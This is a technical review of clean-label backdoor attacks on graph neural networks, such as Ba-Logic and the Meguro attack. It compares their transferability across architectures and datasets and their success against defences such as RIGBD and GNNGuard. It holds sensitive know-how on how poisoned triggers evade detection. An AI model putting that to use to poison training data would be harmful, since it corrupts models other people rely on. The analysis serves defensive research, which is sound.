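The survey *Graph Neural Backdoor* calls a backdoor "transferable" if it works on different types of GNN. Researchers have tested clean-label attacks on other architectures and rerun them on many datasets. Nobody seems to have tried taking a clean-label trigger made for one dataset and using it on another, at least with an ordinary GNN.

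SCLBA, the attack in *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks*, needs no surrogate model. It chooses the node type for its trigger from the training data alone, so the trigger can't depend on the details of one model. With three replaced nodes and a 3% poisoning rate, its ASR was between 98.99% and 100% for GAT and GraphSAGE on all five datasets, about the same as for a GCN. A trigger designed on a surrogate is more likely to fail on other models, because it may exploit something that only the surrogate has learned.

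### The Meguro attack with and without knowledge of the victim

The Meguro attack uses a model's gradients to decide which links to flip. If the attacker knows the victim model's architecture and parameters, the gradients come from that model. Otherwise they come from a surrogate, which is a GIN when the victim is a GCN and a GCN when the victim is a GIN. The table compares the ASR in the two cases at the highest poisoning rate tested.

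| Dataset | GCN victim, known | GCN victim, GIN surrogate | GIN victim, known | GIN victim, GCN surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 61.01% | 68.56% | 68.51% | 73.44% |
| PROTEINS | 60.80% | 67.03% | 71.25% | 66.82% |
| DHFR | 60.65% | 54.43% | 68.94% | 72.99% |
| MUTAG | 48.94% | 18.77% | 58.42% | 73.24% |

On graphs, the attack worked about as well without knowledge of the victim as with it. The average ASR was 61.9% without this knowledge and 62.3% with it, and in five of the eight settings the ASR was higher without it. By contrast, *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) reports a loss for the image attack of Turner and colleagues, which also alters training examples with the help of a model. Its success fell by more than 20% when the victim's architecture differed from the attacker's.

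Meguro and colleagues attribute the rises to source graphs that the victim had misclassified from the start, but their counting rule should already exclude such graphs. The Xu-Picek attack also casts doubt on this explanation. It involved the same mismatch between the attacker's model and the victim, yet its ASR was up to 15 points lower without knowledge of the victim in seven of the eight settings.

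Because the Xu-Picek trigger is random, those falls must come from chance or from the choice of graphs, which depends on the attacker's model, rather than from a badly designed trigger. The Meguro attack also uses that model to choose its source graphs, so the two cases cover different test inputs. The changes of four to eight points that the table shows on the three larger datasets are therefore weak evidence about how well the triggers themselves carry over.

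The changes on MUTAG are much larger and go in opposite directions. On three of the four datasets, triggers designed on one surrogate did better against both victims, whether or not the surrogate matched the victim. The better surrogate was the GCN on MUTAG and DHFR, and the GIN on PROTEINS.

The fall from 48.94% to 18.77% on MUTAG may occur because a GIN sums neighbors' features while a GCN averages them. Extra links between carbon atoms barely change the average, so some of the flips that look best to an attacker using a GIN may do little to a GCN. Meguro and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the results on PROTEINS don't fit the pattern. They also tested only two architectures, both with two layers of the same sizes, and the attacker always knew the victim's training graphs.

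### Ba-Logic from a GCN surrogate to GAT and GIN

The results vary much less for Ba-Logic, which trains triggers to outweigh a node's real neighbours. Zhang and colleagues designed every trigger on a two-layer GCN and used it against three architectures.

| Dataset | GCN | GAT | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 98.52% | 97.12% | 98.97% |
| Pubmed | 96.75% | 94.88% | 99.04% |
| Flickr | 99.98% | 99.72% | 100.0% |
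| OGB-arxiv | 98.04% | 98.43% | 97.62% |

The attack success rate (ASR) differed from the GCN result by at most 2.3 points, for GIN on Pubmed, and was higher on the unseen architecture than on GCN in half the comparisons. Clean accuracy fell slightly more with GAT than with GCN on some datasets, by 1.4 points on Pubmed and 1.2 on Flickr.

Rates this close to 100% could hide differences in how strongly the models respond to the trigger, but the weaker attacks in the same experiments don't have this problem. UGBA-C had an ASR of about 70%, and its results for the three architectures were never more than 5.2 points apart on any dataset. DPGBA-C varied by less than three points. An unfamiliar architecture therefore made little difference even when the success rate had plenty of room to rise or fall. Having the wrong surrogate also doesn't explain why the converted attacks failed, since they failed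 about as often on a GCN.

Zhang and colleagues tested combinations of surrogate and victim models on OGB-arxiv, using the same six architectures in both roles. They report that the attack remained highly effective across these combinations. GraphSAGE and GraphSAINT were slightly harder to attack, which they attribute to how these models sample nodes.

### Models that sample their neighbours

On a large graph, computing every node's vector from all of its neighbours can take too much memory, so several GNNs use random samples. GraphSAGE samples some of each node's neighbours, GraphSAINT trains on small sampled subgraphs, and FastGCN samples a fixed number of nodes for each layer.

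Suppose a paper has 14 real neighbours and a link to one trigger node, and the model averages over five neighbours chosen at random from the 15. The trigger node is in the sample a third of the time, and when it is, it contributes a fifth of the average, compared with a fifteenth if the model used all the neighbours. Sampling therefore leaves the trigger's average weight at a fifteenth, but the trigger is absent from two-thirds of the samples.

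If the victim samples neighbours during training, some poisoned nodes can lose their triggers. A poisoned node without its trigger is just a correctly labelled member of the target class, so the model has to classify it from its real neighbours, which is what the attacker wants to prevent. If the victim also samples neighbours at test time, some triggered nodes will lose their triggers, and the model will classify them normally.

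Zhang and colleagues tested Ba-Logic on two versions of GraphSAGE, three of GraphSAINT and one of FastGCN. Sampling weakened the attack slightly, most of all on FastGCN. They explain that FastGCN samples the same number of nodes whatever the size of the graph, so it rarely picks poisoned nodes in a large one. Sampling leaves out real neighbours just as easily, but the model can still learn the ordinary features of each class from thousands of clean nodes, while only 100 or 200 nodes carry a trigger.

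Among the GraphSAINT versions, the attack did best against the one that samples by random walks. A walk moves along links, so one that reaches a poisoned node can continue into its trigger. A sampler that picks nodes independently is much less likely to include both the poisoned node and its whole trigger. If it kept each node with 20% probability, a sample would contain a poisoned node and all three of its trigger nodes only 0.16% of the time.

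A trigger in the node's own features, like that of the Xia attack, avoids this problem in GraphSAGE.

### Graphs whose linked nodes differ in class

Citation networks are homophilous, meaning that linked papers usually belong to the same class. In a heterophilous graph, linked nodes tend to belong to different classes, so a node's neighbours give less direct evidence of its label. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of older triggers to the strong evidence from real neighbours, so heterophilous graphs are a useful test of Ba-Logic.

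They reran the attack on four such graphs, with a GCN and two models designed for heterophily, ACM-GCN and LINKX, as victims.

| Dataset | Nodes | Classes | GCN | ACM-GCN | LINKX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | 5,201 | 5 | 99.07% | 98.14% | 98.79% |
| Chameleon | 2,277 | 5 | 99.03% | 98.53% | 98.43% |
| Penn | 41,554 | 2 | 96.34% | 96.71% | 95.32% |
| Genius | 421,961 | 2 | 98.17% | 97.92% | 93.71% |

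On Penn and Genius, the attack success rate (ASR) ranges from 93.71% to 99.07%, close to the results on the four main datasets. But the results don't include a rival attack or the models' clean accuracy. On a graph with two classes, a trigger that does nothing could also have a high ASR if the count includes nodes that belong to the target class or that the clean model already misclassifies as that class. So it's unclear how much the attack contributes to the ASR on these two datasets.

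The LINKX results are also surprising because, in its standard form, LINKX doesn't collect features from a node's neighbours. It processes the node's own features separately from its list of links, then combines the two results. The features of an attached trigger node therefore never enter the prediction, although Ba-Logic depends on training those features. The new link does change the list, but a trigger node added at test time wasn't there during training, so the model has no learned weight for it. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they adapted LINKX to accept new nodes, which makes the high ASR hard to interpret.

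They also made synthetic versions of Cora, Pubmed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv in which they varied the share of links that join nodes of the same class. This isolates the effect of that share better than testing on unrelated graphs, which differ in many other ways. The ASR stayed high at every level, while clean accuracy changed considerably. The importance rate of the triggers rose and fell with the ASR, as it had across the different attacks on Cora.

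### A graph with 2.4 million nodes

In the comparison of GCN, GAT and GIN above, Ba-Logic's ASR was at least 94%. It was lower on OGBN-Products, a much larger graph with 2.4 million nodes in 47 classes. Against a GCN, the ASR was 87.07% with a GCN surrogate and 83.69% with a GraphSAGE surrogate. The first figure is 11 points below the corresponding result on OGB-arxiv.

Size may not be the only cause. Nodes in OGBN-Products have about 50 links on average, compared with 14 in OGB-arxiv, so three trigger nodes have to outweigh many more real ones. Zhang and colleagues also used models with five layers instead of two, so each prediction draws on nodes up to five steps away, which adds to the number of real nodes the trigger has to outweigh. They also trained in batches because the graph was too large to process at once. They did not vary these conditions separately.

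The 3.4-point gap between the two surrogates is easier to interpret because the dataset and victim are the same. Designing the trigger on a different architecture made the attack slightly less effective, though other things may also have changed. Clean accuracy after the attack was 78.51% with the GCN surrogate and 80.27% with GraphSAGE, but Zhang and colleagues do not give the clean accuracy without an attack or the number of poisoned nodes. Designing the triggers took less than half an hour and about 23 gigabytes of graphics memory, so the size of the graph is not a major practical obstacle.

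### Whole graphs and missing links

Zhang and colleagues had to change the method to attack whole graphs. The attacker replaces nodes in a target-class graph with the trigger, and training compares the trigger's importance with that of all remaining nodes. With a GCN surrogate, the average ASR over GCN, GAT and GIN victims ranged from 89.67% on PROTEINS to 96.19% on NCI1, close to the results in their comparison with video methods.

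They also adapted the attack to edge prediction, in which a model estimates whether two nodes should have a link. A social network could use such a model to suggest contacts. The attacker attaches a trigger to one of the two nodes and trains the trigger to influence the predicted link more than that node's real neighbours do. On CS, a network of computer science researchers, the adapted attack's ASR was 95.13%, compared with 89.62% for SNTBA, an attack designed for edge prediction.

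The comparison may favour Ba-Logic. SNTBA normally poisons pairs of nodes without a link and then adds a link between them, which is equivalent to changing a label. Zhang and colleagues did not allow this. They say they poisoned nodes from the target class instead, but edge prediction has no node classes to target, only linked and unlinked pairs. It's unclear what the converted version did.

These tests show that training for importance works beyond node classification. The attacker trained new triggers each time, so the tests don't show whether a trigger designed for one task works on another.

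### Poor labels and incomplete features

Standard datasets have cleaner labels than many real ones. When Zhang and colleagues hid or changed training labels, the attack success rate fell less than clean accuracy. Hiding labels in all classes weakened the attack less than changing labels at random or hiding them only in the target class.

The attack's resistance to wrong labels is partly expected. Random label changes give the target label to some nodes from other classes. A surrogate would often assign these nodes a low probability for the target class, and Ba-Logic preferentially poisons such nodes. Suppose the target class on Cora has 190 training papers and a fifth of all labels are wrong. About 38 of the papers labelled with the target class would then belong to other classes, and many of them could be among the 100 that the attacker poisons. The attacker would still change no labels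 but would get some of the benefit of label-flipping from the existing errors. A less accurate victim model may also assign more nodes to the target class by mistake, which can raise the ASR further.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two tests involving the features. Adding random noise to the features mainly affected clean accuracy. The ASR fell more when the attacker could see only some of the features while the victim trained on all of them. This suggests that the attacker needs to know the features well, and that this knowledge perhaps matters more than knowing the architecture. An attacker can't make the trigger outweigh the evidence from features they can't see.

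### What shared message passing explains

Zhang and colleagues attribute Ba-Logic's success on different architectures to message passing, which most GNNs use and which lets a trigger node influence the prediction. The attack's similar results on GCN, GAT and GIN fit this explanation, as do its weaker results on models that sometimes leave the trigger out.

An attack can give very different results on models with the same message passing if they are trained differently. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (Liu and Li, 2025) tested label-flipping attacks on Pubmed, using triggers designed on an ordinary GCN against four victims. One of these attacks, GTA, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 88.8% on a GCN and 88.1% on a GAT, but only 31.5% on a model trained with GRACE and 21.3% with GraphPrompt.

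GRACE uses contrastive learning, which trains a GNN without labels to produce similar vectors for two altered versions of the same graph. A classifier then learns the classes from those vectors. Liu and Li used a two-layer GCN in this test as well, so the message passing was the same kind as in the ordinary GCN, but the labels could influence only the classifier and not the GNN beneath it. This removes most of the usual route by which a model learns to associate a trigger with a class.

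With GraphPrompt, the victim takes a GNN trained on other data, keeps its weights fixed and learns only a small addition for the new task. The GNN itself therefore never trains on the poisoned graph. But this model classified only 43.3% of Pubmed's nodes correctly even without an attack, so its ASR is less informative than GRACE's.

GTA therefore lost 57 points when the training method changed, but less than one when the architecture changed from GCN to GAT. Message passing, which both architectures share, lets a trigger affect the prediction, but the victim model still has to learn to associate the trigger with the target class. Liu and Li did not test clean-label attacks, but correct labels already weaken the training signal, so a clean-label attack could well lose as much when the victim model is trained this way.

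The paper's own attack reduces the loss by training triggers together with additions like those GraphPrompt uses. Its average ASR over the three kinds of training was between 92% and 96% on four datasets. It still relies on false labels, and the attacker has to build a new set of triggers from each dataset.

### Carrying a finished trigger to another dataset

A trigger that worked on several datasets would save the attacker from studying each one first. But most trained triggers have features in a format that doesn't match other datasets. Ba-Logic's generator for Cora takes 1,433 features and produces trigger nodes with the same number, while a node in Pubmed has 500. Even if the numbers were equal, the same position would stand for different words in the two datasets.

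Triggers without trained features are easier to move to another dataset. An attacker could insert the Xu-Picek subgraph into any set of molecules, since it consists only of links, but reusing it would gain little because it was random and a new one should work about as well. A node type such as a chemical element could also carry over between two collections of compounds. But SCLBA requires that element to be rare among the non-target graphs, and an element that is rare in one collection may be common in another. A test on NCI1 and Mutagenicity would be fairly easy to run.

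The closest existing experiment involves a backdoored model rather than poisoned data. *Cross-Context Backdoor Attacks against Graph Prompt Learning* (2024) presents CrossBA, in which the attacker trains a GNN and its trigger together, and a victim then adapts the GNN to a different dataset. In one test the attacker used Cora and the victim used CiteSeer. In another, one used the product network Computers and the other used the product network Photo. The ASR was above 83% in every case, and accuracy fell by at most 6 points.

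CrossBA shows that a backdoor can keep working after the dataset changes when the attacker supplies the model. A clean-label attacker has much less control, because they would have to plant the old trigger in the new training set and rely on the victim's training to connect it with the target class.

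## What inspection and defences find when every label is correct

A dataset's owner can look for tampering by checking the labels, but clean-label attacks are meant to pass that check. The owner can have experts review each example, compare each label with those of similar examples, or train a model and list the examples whose labels it assigns a low probability.

An expert who checks labels can catch a relabelled compound or paper, but not a clean-label attack, because every label is correct. A reviewer who examines more than the label may still notice the trigger. For example, a chemist would see that many of the compounds poisoned by the Xu-Picek attack can't exist, because some of their atoms have too many bonds.

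Comparing an example with similar ones can expose a false label because the label conflicts with the example's other features. Meguro and colleagues point out that relabelled graphs may stand out as outliers for this reason, whereas correctly labelled graphs remain largely consistent with the rest of their class. Suppose a reinforcement learning paper in Cora has four links, three of them to papers on the same topic. If an attacker relabels it as a neural networks paper, its label disagrees with those of at least three of its four neighbours. If the attacker instead adds a trigger to a typical neural networks paper and keeps its correct label, that label would still match those of most of its neighbours.

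### Low confidence as a warning sign

However, many attackers choose atypical examples. A confidence check would list the uncertain nodes that the Xia attack and Ba-Logic tend to select. These nodes may also have neighbours from other classes, so comparing them with similar examples could flag them too.

The check has to exclude the trigger, which may otherwise make a poisoned node look typical of its class. For triggers made of added nodes, a defender could exclude them by using a classifier that takes only each node's own features, which Ba-Logic doesn't change. That wouldn't help against the Xia attack, which puts its trigger in those features.

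Even a check that ignored the trigger would flag many clean nodes if it flagged every training node whose label differed from a clean GCN's prediction. On Pubmed, a clean GCN with its usual error rate would misclassify about 1,340 of the 9,858 training nodes. Ba-Logic poisons 100, so at most one flagged node in 13 would carry a trigger. On OGB-arxiv, the check would flag about 28,000 nodes, of which at most 200 would be poisoned. An expert who reviewed the flagged nodes would find the poisoned ones correctly labelled and might well return them to the training set.

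The defender could instead discard every low-confidence node without review. This would remove a good deal of training data, but it would force the attacker to use more typical nodes. That should weaken Ba-Logic without stopping it, since choosing nodes at random weakened the attack less than removing its importance loss did. Zhang and colleagues did not test a confidence check as a defence, so the size of its effect is an estimate.

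### Links that explain too much

Other defences look for the trigger. Meguro and colleagues tested one that Jiang and Li proposed in 2022 against label-flipping attacks. It inspects the graphs submitted to the trained model, so it doesn't depend on the training labels.

1. For each graph, the defender finds the links that matter most to the model's prediction and computes an explainability score from them.
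2. The defender takes the highest score among the clean test graphs as the threshold.
3. The defender treats any graph with a higher score as poisoned.
4. The defender removes the most important links from that graph and classifies it again.

This threshold flags none of the clean graphs used to set it. But a single clean graph with an unusually high score can raise the threshold enough that many poisoned graphs go undetected. Such a score is more likely in a larger test set, so the highest clean score will tend to be more extreme on NCI1, which has about 820 test graphs, than on MUTAG, which has 38.

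Jiang and Li had reported high detection rates for label-flipping attacks, but when Meguro and colleagues tested the defence, it detected fewer than 20% of the poisoned graphs in most settings. The rate was higher on MUTAG when the victim was a GCN and the attacker knew its parameters. Meguro and colleagues suggest that small compounds receive small triggers, which concentrates the importance on a few links. But the compounds are just as small when the victim is a GIN or the attacker uses a surrogate, so size alone can't explain the higher rate.

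The test favoured the defender in one respect, because the number of links examined equalled the trigger size, which a real defender wouldn't know. But the Meguro attack can delete links as well as add them. A deleted link can't appear among the important links of the altered graph, and the defender can't restore it by removing others.

It's therefore unclear how much the correct labels contributed to the low detection rate. Meguro and colleagues did not test the defence against a label-flipping attack with the same kind of trigger, which would have separated the effect of the labels from that of the trigger.

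### Dropping links at random

For node classification, the strongest defence in these comparisons is RIGBD. Zhang, Lin and colleagues designed it for label-flipping attacks that attach new nodes to existing ones. It relies on the idea that a poisoned node's prediction should change sharply when the link to its trigger is removed. The teams behind RIGBD and Ba-Logic are different, though Enyan Dai belongs to both.

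1. The defender trains a GCN on the poisoned graph, leaving each node's own vector out of the average over its neighbours.
2. The defender deletes each link with a probability of 50% and records the new predictions. The experiments repeat this 20 times, starting from the full graph each time.
3. Each labelled node $i$ gets a score for how much its predictions changed.
4. The defender ranks the nodes by score and assumes that the label of the top node is the target class. Going down the list, the defender stops at the first two consecutive nodes with other labels. The nodes above that point are the suspects.
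5. The defender trains a new model that learns the other nodes' labels as usual but lowers the target-class probability for the suspects.

The score in the third step is

$$s(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_i,\, p_i^{k}\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the vector of class probabilities on the full graph, $p_i^k$ the vector after the $k$-th round of deletions and $K$ the number of rounds. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two vectors are equal and grows as they move apart.

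The first step leaves out the node's own vector because deleting neighbours would otherwise give that vector more weight and change the predictions for clean nodes too. Without the node's own vector, the average over a random half of a clean node's neighbours should stay close to the original. A poisoned node with one link to its trigger loses that link in about ten of the 20 rounds.

On Cora, with ten rounds, clean nodes with one to three links had average scores between 0.51 and 0.66. Nodes poisoned by UGBA with false labels averaged 12.70.

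The last step matters because some triggers can fool a model that never trained on them. It also makes RIGBD effective when it finds only a few poisoned nodes. In a run on OGB-arxiv with two rounds and 10% of links deleted, the defender found about 17% of the nodes poisoned by DPGBA. Removing those nodes and training normally left an ASR of around 80%, while the special training reduced it to 1.86%.

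RIGBD offers little protection when the trigger is in a node's own features, as in the Xing and Xia attacks, because deleting a link would not remove the trigger. Zhang, Lin and colleagues exclude such attacks because they consider added nodes the greater practical threat.

### Why RIGBD misses Ba-Logic

Ba-Logic kept an attack success rate of 93.23% against RIGBD on OGB-arxiv, and between 93% and 96% on the other three datasets. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the correct labels. RIGBD can find a relabelled node because the node's prediction returns to its original class when it loses the trigger. They argue that a clean-label node escapes detection because it already belongs to the target class, so its prediction stays much the same.

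Results for the converted attacks contradict the explanation that correct labels are enough to hide poisoned nodes from RIGBD. These attacks also poison only correctly labelled nodes, yet RIGBD reduced the ASR of UGBA-C to 0.19% and of DPGBA-C to 0.01% on OGB-arxiv. Across all four datasets, no attack other than Ba-Logic kept an ASR above 0.33%.

Ba-Logic's choice of nodes makes its survival more surprising. The table applies the KL formula to made-up nodes in a three-class task. With the trigger, each node has a probability of 0.98 for the target class and 0.01 for each of the other two.

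| Poisoned node | Probabilities without the trigger (target class first) | Change in one round |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelled | 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 | 3.76 |
| Correct label, typical | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Correct label, uncertain | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Correct label, misclassified | 0.16, 0.42, 0.42 | 1.70 |

The explanation fits the typical node, whose prediction hardly changes, but Ba-Logic tends to select nodes like those in the last two rows. If the uncertain node lost its trigger in five of ten rounds, its score would be about 4, roughly six times the average for clean nodes on Cora. An attack that poisons more typical nodes should be harder for RIGBD to find, so Ba-Logic should have done worse than such an attack.

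Training on the poisoned nodes could make the model more confident about them even without their triggers, which would lower these scores, but this would apply to the converted attacks too. The explanation also fits poorly with Zhang and colleagues' finding that Ba-Logic's triggers rank close to the maximum in importance for predictions on poisoned nodes, because removing such important triggers would normally change the prediction.

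So either some other property of Ba-Logic explains the difference, or something went wrong in the test. RIGBD may have failed to find the poisoned nodes, or found them but failed to train the backdoor away. Zhang, Lin and colleagues report how many poisoned nodes RIGBD finds for each attack they test. The same figure for Ba-Logic would show which step failed, but Zhang and colleagues report only the ASR.

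### Pruning and robust models

Zhang and colleagues also tested three defences that limit the influence of unusual neighbours:

- Edge pruning removes links between nodes whose features have a low cosine similarity.
- RobustGCN represents each node by a normal distribution instead of a single vector, and gives less weight to neighbours with a high variance.
- GNNGuard reduces the weight of links between dissimilar nodes during training.

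The table shows the ASR on OGB-arxiv. The figures for false labels come from Zhang, Lin and colleagues, who poisoned 565 nodes, and the others from Zhang and colleagues, who poisoned 200.

| Defence | UGBA, false labels | UGBA-C | DPGBA, false labels | DPGBA-C | Ba-Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.82% | 69.71% | 95.63% | 58.96% | 98.04% |
| Edge pruning | 93.07% | 62.31% | 90.47% | 17.43% | 96.75% |
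| RobustGCN | 90.35% | 44.46% | 90.09% | 29.65% | 97.03% |
| GNNGuard | 95.21% | 40.08% | 94.66% | 43.77% | 95.37% |
| RIGBD | 0.01% | 0.19% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 93.23% |

Correct labels did not protect the converted attacks from these defences. GNNGuard lowered the success rate of UGBA with false labels by less than four points, but lowered that of UGBA-C by almost 30. A trigger that the model has learned only weakly probably needs most of its influence to change a prediction, so even a small reduction can defeat it. The smaller number of poisoned nodes may also have contributed.

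Ba-Logic's resistance to pruning probably comes more from the strength of its triggers than from its similarity constraint. Zhang and colleagues credit the constraint, but UGBA-C has the same kind and lost seven points to pruning, compared with about one for Ba-Logic.

Some of the Cora results are harder to interpret. GNNGuard reduced the ASR of the Xu-Picek attack from 18.22% to 0.00%, but even a model that ignored the trigger would misclassify some test nodes as the target class. Zhang and colleagues may have calculated the ASR differently in the two tests.

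They give no exact clean accuracies for these four defences. In the tests with false labels on OGB-arxiv, RobustGCN lowered clean accuracy by 5 to 10 points compared with an undefended GCN. The drop was at most 3.4 points for GNNGuard, 1.8 for edge pruning and 0.5 for RIGBD.

Ba-Logic's tests don't include outlier detection, which may be their most serious omission. The defender trains an autoencoder to reconstruct the graph, then removes the nodes that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that this reduced UGBA's attack success rate on OGB-arxiv to 0.01% but left DPGBA's at 93.30%, because DPGBA trains its triggers to resemble ordinary nodes. Ba-Logic, like UGBA, doesn't train its triggers this way, so outlier detection might well find them.

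A simpler defence removes links from the best-connected nodes. Zhang and colleagues tested it on OGB-arxiv by removing one to three links from each of the top 5% or 10% of nodes. At least 88% of the trigger links remained, and the attack success rate stayed between 94.75% and 97.71%. Clean accuracy fell from 65.82% without the defence to between 56% and 61%, even though the strongest version removed less than 5% of all links.

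### Four defences designed for Ba-Logic

Zhang and colleagues also designed four defences that discourage a model from relying heavily on a few nodes:

- Explainability regularization adds a penalty during training when a prediction relies on only a few neighbours.
- Gradient masking first trains a model on the poisoned graph, then removes links where a prediction depends too much on one neighbour.
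- Collaborative defence trains several models with different settings and data splits and combines their predictions.
- Sampling and masking repeatedly hides important links during training and penalises the model if its predictions change.

The table gives the results on OGB-arxiv. Without a defence, clean accuracy was 66.58% before the attack and 65.82% after it.

| Defence | ASR, Ba-Logic | Clean accuracy without attack | Clean accuracy with Ba-Logic |
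|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability regularization | 80.06% | 66.51% | 61.83% |
| Gradient masking | 92.36% | 66.52% | 60.97% |
| Collaborative defence | 85.38% | 66.39% | 62.34% |
| Sampling and masking | 81.09% | 66.21% | 60.46% |

These defences weakened Ba-Logic more than the existing ones did, but none stopped it. Its ASR ranged from 79.40% to 95.32% across the four datasets.

The accuracy figures could be more useful to a defender than the reduction in ASR. The defences barely lower accuracy on an unpoisoned graph, but when Ba-Logic has poisoned the graph, they lower it by about 3.5 to 5.4 points on OGB-arxiv and 17 to 20 on Pubmed. A defender who trained a model with and without one of these defences and saw a similar drop in accuracy would have good reason to suspect poisoning. The drop wouldn't identify the poisoned nodes, and the defender would need to know how much the defence normally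 lowers accuracy on similar data.

These tests are weak evidence that defences of this kind can't work. Zhang and colleagues tuned the defences against Ba-Logic, but they had little incentive to find the strongest versions. On Cora, all four defences raised the Fan-Dai attack's success rate, from about 35% to between 43% and 52%. The collaborative defence is also limited because different models can all learn the same trigger if they train on the same poisoned nodes.

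### Defences from other groups

All the results for Ba-Logic against defences come from its own developers. An independent test against RIGBD would be particularly useful because the published explanation doesn't fit the results. In *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, Yang and colleagues tested their defence, PRAETORIAN, against nine attacks on four datasets. PRAETORIAN finds a trigger and the nodes it is attached to by using the correlations inside the trigger and the trigger's influence on other nodes. A trigger trained to have a strong influence could be easier to find this way.

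*Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes SimGuard, a defence based on the finding that triggers in several attacks were unusually similar in both features and structure. SimGuard uses a similarity measure to find likely triggers, then trains a detector to separate them from clean nodes. It can therefore work even when every label is correct. Ba-Logic may make such detection easier, because its similarity penalty tends to make linked trigger nodes resemble each other.

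*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) presents CoGBD, which uses reconstruction errors, as outlier detection does, but gives suspicious nodes less weight in training instead of deleting them. This suits a clean-label attack because a poisoned node is still a correct example of its class, so deleting it wastes information. On graphs without triggers, the errors differ little between nodes, so nearly all nodes keep similar weights and clean accuracy stays close to that of an ordinary GCN.

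Most of these defences apply only to node classification. The defence in *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025) also covers whole graphs and needs only a small amount of clean data. Clean-label attacks make that data harder to collect, since a defender who checks only the labels could include correctly labelled examples that contain a trigger.
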